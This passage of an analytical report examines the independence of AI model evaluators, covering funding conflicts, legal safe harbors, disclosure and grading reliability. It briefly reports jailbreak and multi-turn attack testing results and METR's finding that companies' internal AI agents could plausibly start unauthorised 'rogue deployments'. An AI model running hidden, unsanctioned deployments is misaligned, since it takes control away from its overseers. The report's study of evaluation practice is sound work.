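Adan and colleagues also classified the roles of ten government institutes in three joint tests by the network now called NAAIMES. The institutes that led each test also ran the models. Kenya's role grew from annotating answers in Kiswahili to writing ten tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but the lead institute ran those tasks. Canada, a much richer country, has no documented model runs either. The reports do not show whether Kenya and Canada wanted a larger role.

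The main finding is partly true by definition, as the paper acknowledges. A project counts as partly independent if it controls design and publication but relies on infrastructure that someone else can withdraw, so a project without control over its infrastructure could hardly score higher. The sample is also small, and two of the twelve projects ran no models. Even so, the cases show how a team can have expertise, its own questions and freedom to publish, but still be unable to continue once the credits run out.

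### Where a self-funded project fits

None of the twelve projects is simply a founder paying for API access, so applying the scheme to such a project extends it beyond what Adan and colleagues tested. The founder clearly has design authority, since nobody else chooses the prompts, the grading or the conclusions.

It is harder to say who has authority over the project's infrastructure. The founder controls the code and transcripts, and no company can withdraw the founder's savings. But the project also needs the model, which comes from the company being tested. SAfriSenti also paid for cloud services, but it could probably have switched providers if one had closed its account. A project testing Claude would still depend on Anthropic after switching, because every host needs Anthropic's consent to offer the model.

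A self-funded test of closed models is therefore closest to Uhura, which the paper classifies as dependent innovation with partial independence. Paying for access arguably gives the founder partial infrastructure authority, which would move the project into constrained independence but not raise its rating. Lelapa AI, a South African company in that category, depended on free Microsoft credits and also got only a partial rating. The paper's coding is a little uneven here, because Uhura and AfroBench, another African benchmark, also used provider credits but are coded as having no infrastructure authority.

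If the same founder tested open-weight models on their own or rented machines, they would hold both kinds of authority. Their independence could be high, limited mainly by time and money. Many projects test both kinds of model, so it makes more sense to rate the independence of each test than that of the whole project.

The group Qhala criticised an OpenAI medical benchmark using the benchmark's published documentation. It is the nearest African case to a project that grades companies from public documents, as AI Lab Watch did. Adan and colleagues rated Qhala as independent only in its critique.

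### Legal exposure without an employer

PAAI does not cover a tester's legal risks. Longpre and colleagues identify two US laws that AI companies could use to sue testers. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows civil suits over unauthorised access to a computer, though how it applies to adversarial prompts is legally complicated. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act covers people who bypass technical protections on copyrighted works. Some violations of either law are also crimes. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI, the company alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking, so the risk isn't purely theoretical.

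Evaluators also take on legal risk through their contracts with the companies. If a third party makes a claim against Anthropic over a customer's use of its services in breach of the usage policy, Anthropic's terms require the customer to defend Anthropic and pay any resulting judgment. The terms generally limit damages to the previous 12 months' fees, but that limit does not apply here. An evaluator seems unlikely to face such a claim, but a founder who signed up in their own name could be personally liable.

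Since 2022, the US Department of Justice has had a policy of not charging people for good-faith security research. Ilona Cohen, chief legal and policy officer at HackerOne, which connects businesses with outside security researchers, told CyberScoop that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". For example, testing whether a chatbot abandons a correct answer when a user wrongly objects is not obviously a search for a security flaw.

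### Proposals for a safe harbor

Longpre and colleagues want companies to make two commitments. Under a *legal safe harbor*, a company promises not to sue good-faith researchers who follow published rules, such as reporting flaws promptly and keeping the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Under a *technical safe harbor*, it protects researchers' accounts by letting them appeal suspensions and reinstating accounts suspended by mistake. Evaluators need both because a company that has promised not to sue can still close an account.

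The proposed safe harbor would protect researchers based on how they behave, which suits founders without credentials. But the proposal also suggests letting universities and nonprofits decide who gets access, which might again leave out founders without connections at those institutions. After reading an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to "academic research related to model safety". It is unclear whether this includes someone with no academic post.

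*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) supports protections for outside evaluators, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that companies don't have to wait for a law. They can publish testing permissions and promise not to retaliate against people who report flaws. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests putting a safe harbor in the evaluator's contract, but this helps only evaluators a company has invited.

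In January 2026 HackerOne released a standard safe harbor for AI research. Companies that adopt it agree not to take legal action over good-faith research, to grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms, and to support researchers if third parties pursue claims. The safe harbor covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls, so a retailer whose chatbot is built on another company's model probably couldn't authorise attacks on the model itself. HackerOne named no adopters in its announcement.

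CyberScoop reports that Anthropic's policy for people who report security flaws allows researchers to do only what is "minimally required" to prove that a flaw exists, and forbids them to disclose it to anyone else without "notice" from Anthropic. Those rules work for someone who has found a single flaw, but fit badly with an evaluation that has to trigger the same failure hundreds of times to measure how often it happens.

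### Why companies restrict access

Someone who asks a model for help with a weapon may be testing the model or may want the weapon. Longpre and colleagues accept that companies need to tell the two apart without much extra cost, and consider this the main challenge for a technical safe harbor. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* says that supporting outsiders could strain the companies' staff, and that outsiders with enough access could leak proprietary information, though it calls this unlikely. Anthropic says it coordinates disclosure to prevent harm to its customers and others.

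Companies can reasonably limit access to unreleased models and model internals because of the risk of leaks and the staff time that access requires. These reasons do little to justify suspending an ordinary API account, since its owner sees only what other paying customers see. The serious concern with those accounts is misuse. A prompt appeal to a person who can read the research plan would resolve many doubtful cases.

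## Conflicts of interest with and without outside funders

A conflict of interest is a financial, career or personal stake that could bias what an evaluator studies, finds or publishes. Self-funding removes one conflict, because founders who pay for their own tests have no funder to please, and several of them give this as a reason to trust their results. Other conflicts remain, and some get worse when a project has no income. For example, a founder with three months of savings left needs the next job, client or grant more than a salaried researcher does.

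### How money can bias an honest test

An evaluator can report every number truthfully and still mislead readers through the choice of what to test and how. For example, a company that pays for an evaluation may ask whether its model refuses to help with weapons, but not whether the model gives in to a persistent user. Readers would then learn nothing about how the model responds to persistence, even if the reported results were accurate.

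Two respectable test methods can give the same model very different scores. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem on 30% of its attempts. It scores 30% if the evaluator allows one attempt per problem, but about 83% if the evaluator allows five and counts a problem as solved when any attempt succeeds (1 − 0.7⁵, assuming the attempts are independent). A company selling a capable model will prefer the second method, and a company arguing that its model isn't dangerous will prefer the first.

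When grading methods disagree widely, an evaluator can also influence the score by choosing the grader. Failure First, the single-operator project that scored 17 organisations, reports a case in which two methods agreed only slightly better than chance, with a kappa of 0.126 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Another way to tilt a comparison is to run the client's model at its highest reasoning effort and a rival's at its default.

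Selective publication can mislead even when every test is sound. If an evaluator runs 20 comparisons between models that don't really differ, and each has a 5% chance of a striking result by luck, the chance of at least one striking result is 64%. A report on only that comparison would look convincing to readers who didn't know about the other 19.

An evaluator who hopes for another contract can bias the results without lying, by settling doubtful choices in the client's favour, perhaps unknowingly.

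### Sponsorship in medicine

Medical researchers have measured this effect for decades. *Scope and Impact of Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research* (Bekelman, Li and Gross, 2003) pooled eight earlier analyses covering 1,140 studies. The odds of a conclusion favourable to industry were 3.6 times as high in industry-sponsored studies as in the rest (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 4.91). If half of the other studies favoured industry, an odds ratio of 3.6 would mean that 78% of the industry-sponsored ones did.

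A later review, *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017), found a smaller gap. It gathered 75 papers that compared drug and device studies by funder. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. They did no worse than other studies on the usual checks of trial quality, and did better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. The bias probably entered through choices that those checks don't cover, such as testing a new drug against a weak dose of an old one.

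In both reviews, sponsors could not be assigned to studies at random. Companies may pay for trials of drugs that already look promising, which would explain part of the difference without any bias.

The mechanisms carry over to AI fairly well, since an AI evaluator makes the same kinds of choices, but the effect sizes don't. A drug company normally wants one result, that the drug is safe and works, whereas an AI company may want a high score on a mathematics test and a low one on a test of hacking. Outsiders can also repeat many tests of a public model for a few hundred dollars, which nobody can do with a clinical trial. Failure First cites Bekelman and colleagues to argue that AI evaluation has the same conditions that biased drug research, but concedes that nobody has the data to test this. Such a test would need a set of evaluation results sorted by how independent the evaluators were.

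### Payment and free access at METR and FAR.AI

METR accepts free model access from AI companies but no payment, which is a stricter policy than most funded evaluators have. In her earlier post, Barnes wrote that METR was still open to gifts from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR now bans donations from AI company employees, which addresses a fairly obvious conflict of interest, because employees often own shares in their company.

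Free model access is harder to classify. METR uses it for engineering as well as evaluations. At the price used earlier in this report, $20 per million output tokens, a billion free output tokens would be worth $20,000. Barnes candidly listed this access among METR's conflicting incentives.

METR has also described how its need for access affected its work. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. The companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on earlier arrangements. But any of them could withdraw without METR announcing it, and they could redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions.

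METR admits that its need for good relationships with the companies influenced these terms and smaller decisions about which redactions to contest. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies, but it stands by its conclusions. A reader commented under the report that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." That seems right, and it would still be true if METR paid for all its model usage.

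FAR.AI takes company money, but its consulting policy in *We are committed to transparency* limits income from for-profit AI developers, and from charities acting on their behalf, to 10% of its annual revenue. It charges developers market rates where practical, so that donors don't subsidise them, and promises to disclose what share of its revenue comes from this work. Its leadership must approve each engagement.

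FAR.AI also keeps the right to publish insights that contain no confidential information, and says it has turned down contracts that restricted its rights. It may delay a finding to prevent harm, for example until a company has fixed a vulnerability, but not to protect a company from its competitors. The weak point is confidentiality, because FAR.AI signs non-disclosure agreements and often cannot comment on that work, including its tests of unreleased models. It does, however, refuse any agreement that would stop it from commenting freely on public models.

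A 10% cap limits the damage from losing a client. If FAR.AI's revenue were $10 million, it could lose every developer at once and still have $9 million. It is unclear whether the cap covers grants from the fund backed by the Frontier Model Forum, one of FAR.AI's main supporters. That depends on whether the fund acts "on behalf of" the companies behind it.

A solo founder can't easily copy this rule. A single $5,000 contract would exceed a 10% cap unless the founder had at least $45,000 of other income.

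### OpenAI and FrontierMath

The clearest failure of disclosure in AI evaluation so far involved Epoch AI, a respected nonprofit. In November 2024 Epoch released FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems written by professional mathematicians, without mentioning that OpenAI had paid for the work. On December 20 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% on the benchmark, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch acknowledged OpenAI's support in a new version of its paper the same day.

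OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Epoch said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train models on them, and that Epoch had held back a separate set of problems to check for this. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems did not know about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, said that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for transparency.

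The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. This doesn't show that OpenAI cheated, because OpenAI had used more computing power, and the released model and the set of problems also differed. But readers in December 2024 couldn't properly weigh OpenAI's score without knowing who had paid for the test and who held the answers.

Epoch AI now lists the FrontierMath engagement on its funding page and is committed to disclosing research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry. The page also lists two newer contracts with OpenAI, one for an audit of FrontierMath's data and one for a verifier that checks solutions to its open problems. Epoch may leave out engagements under $30,000, which is little money for a nonprofit of its size but would support a founder like Ted for most of a year.

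The case is also relevant to self-funded projects. If a founder accepts company money for one test and signs a contract to keep it secret, the founder's other reports lose credibility when the contract becomes public. A founder who had refused the money would have had no funding to hide, but probably couldn't have paid dozens of mathematicians.

### A few philanthropic funders

Evaluators that avoid company money depend mainly on philanthropy, much of it from a handful of sources. Epoch AI lists its donations since 2022, and those with stated amounts total about $50.1 million. About $47.8 million of that came from Coefficient Giving. The list leaves out donations below $70,000 and income from clients, but Epoch would struggle to replace this donor.

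*Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an article in the newsletter *Inside the Black Box*, estimates that Coefficient Giving supplies 30% to 40% of all tracked funding for AI safety. The estimate is rough, since the article uses the same $336 million total for AI safety grants since 2017 and for grants to all causes since 2011. Its figures for Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, come from tax filings and are more reliable. Redwood's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9 million. It still had $6.5 million in assets, enough for about 27 months at that rate of spending if it could spend all of them.

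Philanthropic money creates a weaker conflict than a company contract because philanthropists don't sell AI models. It may still affect which questions evaluators ask, because a researcher who needs a grant will choose topics the funder cares about. Some donors also have ties to AI companies. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient Giving's predecessor, is married to Anthropic's president and joined the company in January 2025. Jaan Tallinn, who led an early investment round in Anthropic, is the main funder of SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' safety practices.

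SaferAI ranks Anthropic first but has also downgraded it three times, so its record doesn't suggest simple favouritism. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that Karnofsky's job had influenced grants, and no mechanism that would prevent such influence. Readers should know about these ties, but the ties are weak evidence that any particular score is wrong.

Many unfunded founders are applying to the same few donors, and they can spend years trying to convince them before receiving any money. According to the same article, the founder of Coordinal Research, an independent AI safety project whose $1 million bid to Coefficient Giving failed, described the field as "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them".

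### The charge that evaluators serve the companies

Some critics, mostly people who want governments to stop the most dangerous AI development, argue that outside evaluators help AI companies more than they restrain them. The companies decide who gets early access, and evaluators advertise the companies as partners. Staff move between the two, so evaluators share the companies' assumptions and may hope to work there later. The critics also argue that a company should have to show that its system is safe, and that evaluators in effect let it proceed until someone outside shows that the system is dangerous.

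Defenders reply that few people understand these systems, and that financial regulators also hire from the banks they oversee. They think critics should point to bad decisions instead of former employers. They add that lawmakers can require outside testing more easily if competent testers already exist. Legislation has moved in their favour. Kalkar and colleagues describe an Illinois law, enacted in July 2026, that will require yearly independent audits of large AI developers from 2028.

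METR's need for access to AI companies puts real pressure on it, but the charge that it is subordinate to them goes too far. METR's own report confirms that this need made it gentler in places. Yet METR also published, without needing the companies' approval, the conclusion that their internal AI agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. A company that only wanted favourable publicity would not have chosen that finding.

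Self-funding removes only some conflicts of interest. A founder who tests models through a paid account has no partnership with the AI companies to protect and can freely publish unflattering comparisons. But the founder may still share the companies' assumptions, have worked for one of them, or want to join one.

### The conflicts that self-funding leaves

The most personal of these conflicts is attachment to an idea. Someone who has worked unpaid for 18 months on failures in long conversations, as Ted has, will find it hard to conclude that those failures are rare. A salaried researcher can be just as stubborn, but will be paid for the next project if this one fails. A null result may end a founder's project and leave them with nothing in return for the savings they spent.

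Some founders also have something to sell. A consultant who protects companies against a certain kind of attack gains when a report finds that attack to be common. In the runway example earlier, 38 hours of client work covered a month of living and evaluation costs, so an alarming report that attracts one steady client could earn back its cost many times over. The finding may still be true, but readers need to know about the consultancy before deciding how carefully to check the finding.

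The prospect of a job can have the opposite effect. AI companies pay well and are among the most likely employers for anyone who has shown that they can test models. A founder who hopes to join one may soften the criticism, or choose technically impressive tests over dull ones that matter more to users. The founder of the reliability panels was unusually open about this and published a plan for what would happen if an AI company made an offer.

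Hoping for a grant affects a project's choice of topic more than its results. A founder who reads that a funder cares about catastrophic risks has a reason to describe a test of office errors as a step towards measuring those risks. This effect starts before the founder applies for any grant, while the project can still truthfully call itself unfunded.

Self-funded evaluators can still have a financial tie to AI companies through shares. Tech Policy Press points out that assessors may come from AI companies and usually can't sell their shares there until after a certain period. A former employee who lives on such shares pays for the project personally, but the money came from a company that the project may test. The main worry is that most people find it harder to think badly of a company when their savings are in its shares. Profit from trading is a lesser worry, because one small report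 will hardly move the share price. Funded evaluators can have the same conflict. Epoch AI, for example, discloses on its funding page that it invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks.

Finally, a founder without an institution needs to attract readers, because nobody has to read the report. A finding that the model behaved as expected attracts few subscribers or donors, so the founder has an incentive to favour dramatic failures. Kalkar and colleagues recognise this problem for paid evaluators and propose that they should never earn more for a favourable result or for finding more failures. A rule about pay cannot remove the incentive for a founder who is rewarded with readers.

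Company funding tends to bias an evaluation towards what the company wants to hear, and the need for attention often biases it towards alarm. A reader who compares a report of each kind learns only that they disagree, because the two biases don't cancel out.

### A project that gave itself the top score

Failure First, which also styles itself F41LUR3-F1R57, published a report in March 2026 on the independence of AI safety organisations. It covers seven AI companies, four evaluators, four government bodies, the US Department of Defense and the project itself. The scoring system has seven criteria, mostly adapted from the rules of other industries:

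| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Revenue independence | Less than 30% of revenue from any one source |
| Governance separation | Commercial decisions cannot override the safety function |
| Independent audit | An outsider audits the organisation |
| Constraint transparency | The organisation publishes its safety constraints and any changes to them |
| Research agenda independence | The main sources of revenue do not set the agenda |
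| Incident reporting | The organisation discloses when someone tests or relaxes a safety constraint |
| Competition disclosure | The organisation discloses when competition influences a safety decision |

Each criterion earns 0 points if it is absent, 1 if partial, 2 if self-reported and 3 if verified, for a maximum of 21. The AI companies scored 1 to 4, the evaluators 5 to 7, and the government bodies 4 to 7. Failure First gave itself the highest score, 9, but still classed that as low. It credited itself with a very independent research agenda and marked itself down for weak governance and the lack of an outside audit.

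The criteria suit large organisations but are little help in assessing a project with one operator and no revenue. A project without customers has no commercial department to separate from its safety work and few competitive pressures to disclose. The revenue rule is odder still, because the report elsewhere criticises the British and Australian safety institutes for depending on a single funder, their governments. A self-funded project also depends on a single funder, who writes the conclusions. None of the seven criteria covers the author's personal stake in the findings.

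Failure First had at least two such stakes. The report links its results to the project's own theory that safety measures can cause the harm they are meant to prevent. It calls this link its most consequential finding, but acknowledges having no direct measurements to support it. Its list of documents also includes a "Foresight Independence Appendix" in a folder named "grants", which suggests that the project was preparing or had considered an application to the Foresight Institute. If so, a top score for independence might have helped the application.

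The project is open about many of its limits. It warns that it computed all the scores itself, which is a particular problem for its own. It interviewed nobody at the other organisations, used two scales for one measure, and calls the results a source of hypotheses. It again came first on a separate measure of disclosure, but said this reflected its tiny size more than real transparency. An AI agent wrote the report, with a note that human researchers should review it before it informs policy. If the agent ran on a model from one of the seven companies, the project depended on a company it was rating.

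The report has some problems that it doesn't list among its limits. It claims that events affecting independence "accelerated sharply" in early 2026, with about 20 of its 55 entries falling in March. But the March entries include updates and newly computed scores, which means that much of the rise reflects when the project did its work. The report also sorts all 55 entries into four kinds of failure, even though some of them record ordinary baseline scores and six concern the project itself.

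Its most serious error concerns METR. Failure First states that METR's "evaluation contracts come from the frontier labs it evaluates", compares METR to auditors whose clients hire and pay them, and estimates that 30% to 50% of METR's revenue depends on the organisations it evaluates. These claims contradict what METR and Barnes have published about METR's funding. Failure First cites publicly disclosed contracts and grants in general but names none.

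METR's statements are also self-reported, but they are specific and consistent over time, and a single invoice could disprove them. Failure First's claim might be partly defensible if it counted free tokens as revenue, but it referred to contracts and payment. Failure First used these supposed contracts as its main example of "funding capture", the most common failure in its data. The error made METR look more dependent on company money and an unfunded project look better by comparison. This doesn't prove bias, but an email to METR would probably have caught the mistake, and a single operator with a thesis to support had little reason to send one.

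### Disclosure rules, cooling-off periods and recusal

Most remedies for conflicts of interest assume an organisation with several people and a contract with the company. AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, sets minimum operating conditions for independent third-party evaluations. Unlike the policies of METR and FAR.AI, it applies to several evaluators, so readers don't have to compare separate sets of promises. Dave and colleagues name METR, Transluce, RAND and SecureBio among the forum's eight founding members, which means the evaluators wrote the standard for their own work. This is common in young professions, but it is another reason to want outside endorsement. Dave and colleagues also report that the European AI Office has endorsed key provisions.

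*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes stricter rules for auditors with deep access to AI companies. They would have to disclose their financial relationships, including any shares in the companies they audit, and wait out a cooling-off period when moving between an AI company and an auditor. Standard contracts would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that could become auditors, so they have their own interest in creating this market.

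A solo founder can adopt some of these measures. Publishing a list of shareholdings, clients, and pending grant and job applications is free, though it gives up some privacy. The founder could also promise not to work for any tested company for a year, but that is expensive for someone living on savings, and nobody would enforce it.

Recusal, the usual remedy for a serious conflict, doesn't work well for a project run by one person. In an organisation, a researcher whose partner works at Anthropic can leave the tests of Claude to a colleague. A lone founder with the same conflict has no colleague to take over. The founder can drop Claude from the comparison, but then readers lose the score they may have wanted most. The founder can also have somebody else grade Claude's answers, but will still have written the questions.

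### Pooled funding

Tech Policy Press published a plan in July 2025 that would have AI companies pay for evaluations without choosing the evaluators. Each leading company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI to a fund, or roughly $10 million to $50 million each for companies then spending $19 billion to $100 billion. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. Evaluators who worked with only one company would have to rotate after a set period.

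Kalkar and colleagues want the law to require companies to pay for evaluations. As a warning, they cite the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid agencies to rate their securities and could switch agencies if they disliked the rating. Under their plan, a separately governed administrator would collect the fees, and a committee would assign each evaluation to a qualified organisation. A company could object to an evaluator that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked qualifications, but couldn't choose a more lenient one.

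This plan allows for evaluators as small as an individual consultancy, and it reserves part of the fund for new entrants and shared methods, with open grants for a limited time. Another part would pay for replications that neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto. But evaluators would need certification, secure handling of sensitive data and enough cash to reach the first payment milestone, which a founder with a few months of runway may not have. The administrator and most of the other bodies in the plan don't exist yet.

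Pooled funding deals well with the incentive to please a paying client, but it would not make a founder any less attached to a thesis. It would also give a founder who wanted the fund's next assignment a new reason to avoid controversy.

### Whether disclosure reduces bias

Few of these remedies are open to a lone founder, so much depends on disclosure, which experiments suggest can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked people to guess the value of coins in a jar that they saw briefly from a distance. Each guesser got advice from someone who had seen the jar up close. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, while others earned more when it was high.

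Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those paid for high guesses suggested about $20 if the guesser didn't know about the conflict and about $24 if the guesser did. Guessers discounted the advice after disclosure, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so they ended up worse off. The experimenters suggested that advisers may exaggerate more after disclosure either because they expect people to discount what they say or because they feel that a warning gives them licence to be biased.

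An AI evaluation differs greatly from a guessing game, because an evaluator has a reputation to lose and has to show some of the working, whereas the advisers in the game would never meet the guessers again. The licence effect could still apply to founders who open every report with the words "no outside funding". After declaring themselves independent, they may look less hard for other reasons to doubt their own judgement.

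Disclosure works better when people can still avoid the conflict. In experiments reported in *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014), advisers who could choose whether to accept a conflict were more likely to turn it down if they would have to disclose their decision. A founder considering a consulting contract has the same choice, so a public promise to list every client may help mainly by discouraging the founder from taking contracts that create conflicts.

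Readers often trust a study less when it discloses industry funding, even if the study is rigorous. Kesselheim and colleagues (2012), in *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, sent American doctors invented summaries of drug trials and varied both the quality of the trial and the stated funder. The odds that a doctor would prescribe the drug were about half as high when the funder was a drug company as when it was the US National Institutes of Health. This happened with strong trials as well as weak ones. If readers of AI evaluations do the same, they will underrate careful tests funded by companies and put too much trust in careless tests that were self-funded.

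A disclosure that covers only funding encourages that mistake. It is more useful if the founder also states the particular stake and the result it would favour, such as "I sell training against this attack, so I gain if it looks common." Readers then know which of the founder's choices to check first.

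## What is lost without outside review

Even when a project discloses its interests, someone has to check its work for mistakes, and many self-funded projects have nobody to do this. Without a competent outside reviewer, errors stay in the findings, and readers hold off on believing even the findings that are correct.

Without outside review, a project can lose both error checking and recognition from readers, but these losses don't always go together. A stranger who reads the code may find a serious mistake without making the project any better known. A famous co-author can win over readers without checking anything.

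### Too few comparisons

The 500 comparisons on TSArena, the public voting site, covered 12 categories, or about 42 per category. If each comparison gets one vote and one kind of answer wins half the votes in a category, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 42), or about 15 percentage points. The true rate could then plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 65%.

The uncertainty grows when the votes are split by model. If the site tested ten models equally often, each would appear in only about eight of a category's 42 comparisons, and the margin of error for its win rate would be roughly 34 percentage points. Ten models also form 45 pairs, so in a given category many pairs would never be compared.

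A five-point margin of error for each model in each category would require about 23,000 comparisons. TSArena's founders disclosed that their samples were still growing, but a visitor who sees a ranked list of models may not do this arithmetic. A reviewer with some statistical training would probably insist on printing the margins beside the ranks.

### When graders disagree

Readers can count the items in a test, but they usually can't see how reliable the grading was. The standard way to measure this is to have two graders mark the same answers and then calculate Cohen's kappa, which corrects their agreement for luck:

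κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of answers on which the graders agreed, and pₑ is the share on which they would have agreed by chance if each had given its usual mix of verdicts without looking at the answers.

Failure First published both numbers for 3,218 answers to its test prompts. One set of verdicts came from a keyword rule that looked for signs of a helpful answer, such as step-by-step formatting, and the other came from several language models. The two methods agreed on 50.1% of the answers and would have agreed on 31.7% by chance, so kappa was (0.501 − 0.317) / (1 − 0.317), or 0.27.

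Without a correction for chance, a high agreement rate can be meaningless. *Reliability check on my own dataset's annotation layer* describes how the maker of a small text dataset had machines and an independent volunteer apply six yes-or-no rules to 100 scenes. ChatGPT 5.5 agreed with the volunteer 84.5% of the time, the best result of any machine. But for most of the rules, nearly every scene had the same answer. A grader that never read the scenes and always gave the more common answer for each rule would have agreed with the volunteer about 90% of the time.

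One of the rules required judgement about whether the writer had turned an abstract state into a concrete physical detail. The volunteer found nine scenes that did this, while the five machines found 0, 1, 40, 72 and 78.

The kappa of 0.126 mentioned earlier comes from a different set of 1,989 answers, which Failure First also graded by keyword rule and by language model. It means that the two methods achieved only about an eighth of the possible agreement beyond chance. If chance agreement was again near 32%, the methods gave the same verdict on about 40% of the answers.

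Failure First's comparison of a larger set of 4,875 answers shows how much the grading method can change a published score. The keyword rule counted 79.0% of them as compliance with a harmful request. The language models counted 16.9% as full compliance and another 10.3% as partial. Either method could have produced a headline figure, and a reader who saw only one result would not know how much the other differed.

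The choice of grader can also reverse a ranking. By the keyword rule, OpenAI's models complied in 81% of their graded answers and Mistral's in 69%, so OpenAI's looked less safe. The language models used as graders confirmed full or partial compliance in only 25% of the OpenAI answers and 36% of the Mistral ones. The prompts differed between companies, so neither pair of figures is a fair comparison, but the reversal is a good reason to ask any evaluator how they graded. The keyword rule apparently counted long, polite refusals as compliance, which penalizes models that explain why they are refusing.

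A low kappa doesn't show which grader is wrong. Both graders could be wrong here, since the project had no human verdicts for the full set. Kappa can also mislead if the graders aren't independent. Across all 39,385 answers in Failure First's collection, kappa was 0.947, or nearly perfect agreement, because 37,396 of the answers had two verdicts from the same source. The project noticed this itself and discarded the figure.

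### A grader that got three answers right

Failure First's *When your safety grader is wrong* describes a similar mistake in a draft conference paper. The project had used a small language model as the grader because it ran quickly on a cheap computer. The project then checked the grader internally on 20 answers whose correct labels were known, and it got three right. It labelled most answers "partial", including clear refusals and answers to harmless questions.

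The draft had reported that a multi-turn attack on the model DeepSeek-R1 succeeded at least partly in 100% of conversations and fully in 30%. When the project regraded 20 conversations, partly by hand, those figures became 85% and 65%. The bad grader had overstated the rate of at least partial success and understated the rate of full success, so no simple correction factor would have fixed both figures.

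Failure First deserves credit for publishing this error, but it made a smaller one in calling the grader worse than random. Guessing among five labels would be right 20% of the time. The grader got three of 20 answers right, which is compatible with a true accuracy of anywhere from about 5% to 36%, so the sample is too small to distinguish it from random guessing. The project now rejects any grader that scores below 70% on a sample of at least 20 answers. With exactly 20, a grader whose true accuracy is 60% would still pass about a quarter of the time.

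A careful founder can therefore find many errors alone, but people tend to check the parts they already doubt. Failure First doubted its graders and tested them repeatedly, but it missed its own false claim about METR's funding, probably because the claim fitted what the project expected.

Working alone also limits how well a founder can check a grader. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compared eight language models with two experts who read incident reports independently. Two experts may disagree, so a model that differs from one of them is not necessarily wrong. The reliability panels had a single human rater, so nobody could tell how much of the "correct" labelling reflected that person's preferences.

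### Prompts, training data and wide claims

A founder who is looking for failures will want to keep the prompts that produce them. Suppose a model fails each of 200 draft prompts 20% of the time, at random. One run gives about 40 failures. If the founder keeps only those 40 prompts and publishes the results from that run, the reported failure rate is 100%, but a second run of the same prompts would give about eight failures.

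Comparisons between models are distorted even more. A second model with the same weakness, tested only on the 40 selected prompts, would also fail about eight of them and look five times as safe as the first. This isn't visible in the final list of prompts. An outsider could discover it by rerunning the test, if the company still offers the model, or by asking for the 160 prompts the founder dropped.

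Test items in a model's training data are hard to detect. If a model has memorised the answers to 30% of the items and can solve 40% of the rest, it scores 58%, and readers will overestimate its ability. Publishing the items lets other people check them, but also makes it more likely that models will be trained on them. Nobody outside the company can search a closed model's training data, so the best evidence is usually indirect, such as a lower score on new items of similar difficulty. Someone has to write those items and check that they are as difficult, preferably someone who doesn't know which result the founder hopes for.

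The last kind of error is in the wording of the conclusion. Failure First used language models to check the responses that the keyword rule had marked as compliant, and confirmed only about a third of them. It then advised regulators to divide the failure rates in other keyword-based tests by two or three. Yet in its own data, the share of these verdicts that the check rejected ranged from 43% for one company's models to 90% for another's, and from 0% to 100% for individual tested models. A test with other keywords might need a very different correction, or hardly any. The project called its factor rough, but a reviewer would probably have asked it to drop the advice or to try the factor on somebody else's benchmark first.

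This kind of mistake may be the easiest for an outsider to catch, because the reader needs no money or model access and only has to compare the last page of the report with the method. Authors are bad at catching it because they know what they meant.

### How much a famous name helps

Even if a founder avoids all these errors, readers may not believe the results. Experiments on peer review give some idea of how much an author's name matters when the work is the same.

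Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, used a real finance paper by two of the study's own authors: Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate with about 54,000 citations, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher with 42. Both worked at the same university. A journal editor invited more than 3,300 researchers to review the paper. In the three main groups the invitation named no author. The reviewers then received a manuscript that showed only Inoua's name, no name, or only Smith's:

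| Name on the manuscript | Reports | Recommended "reject" | Recommended "accept" or "minor revision" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua (little known) | 101 | 65.4% | 9.9% |
| None | 110 | 48.2% | 23.6% |
| Smith (Nobel laureate) | 102 | 22.6% | 58.8% |

The rejection rate was 17 percentage points higher with the unknown name than for the anonymous version, and 26 points lower with the famous name. Reviewers also gave different answers to factual-sounding questions, such as whether the data supported the conclusions, even though they were reading the same data.

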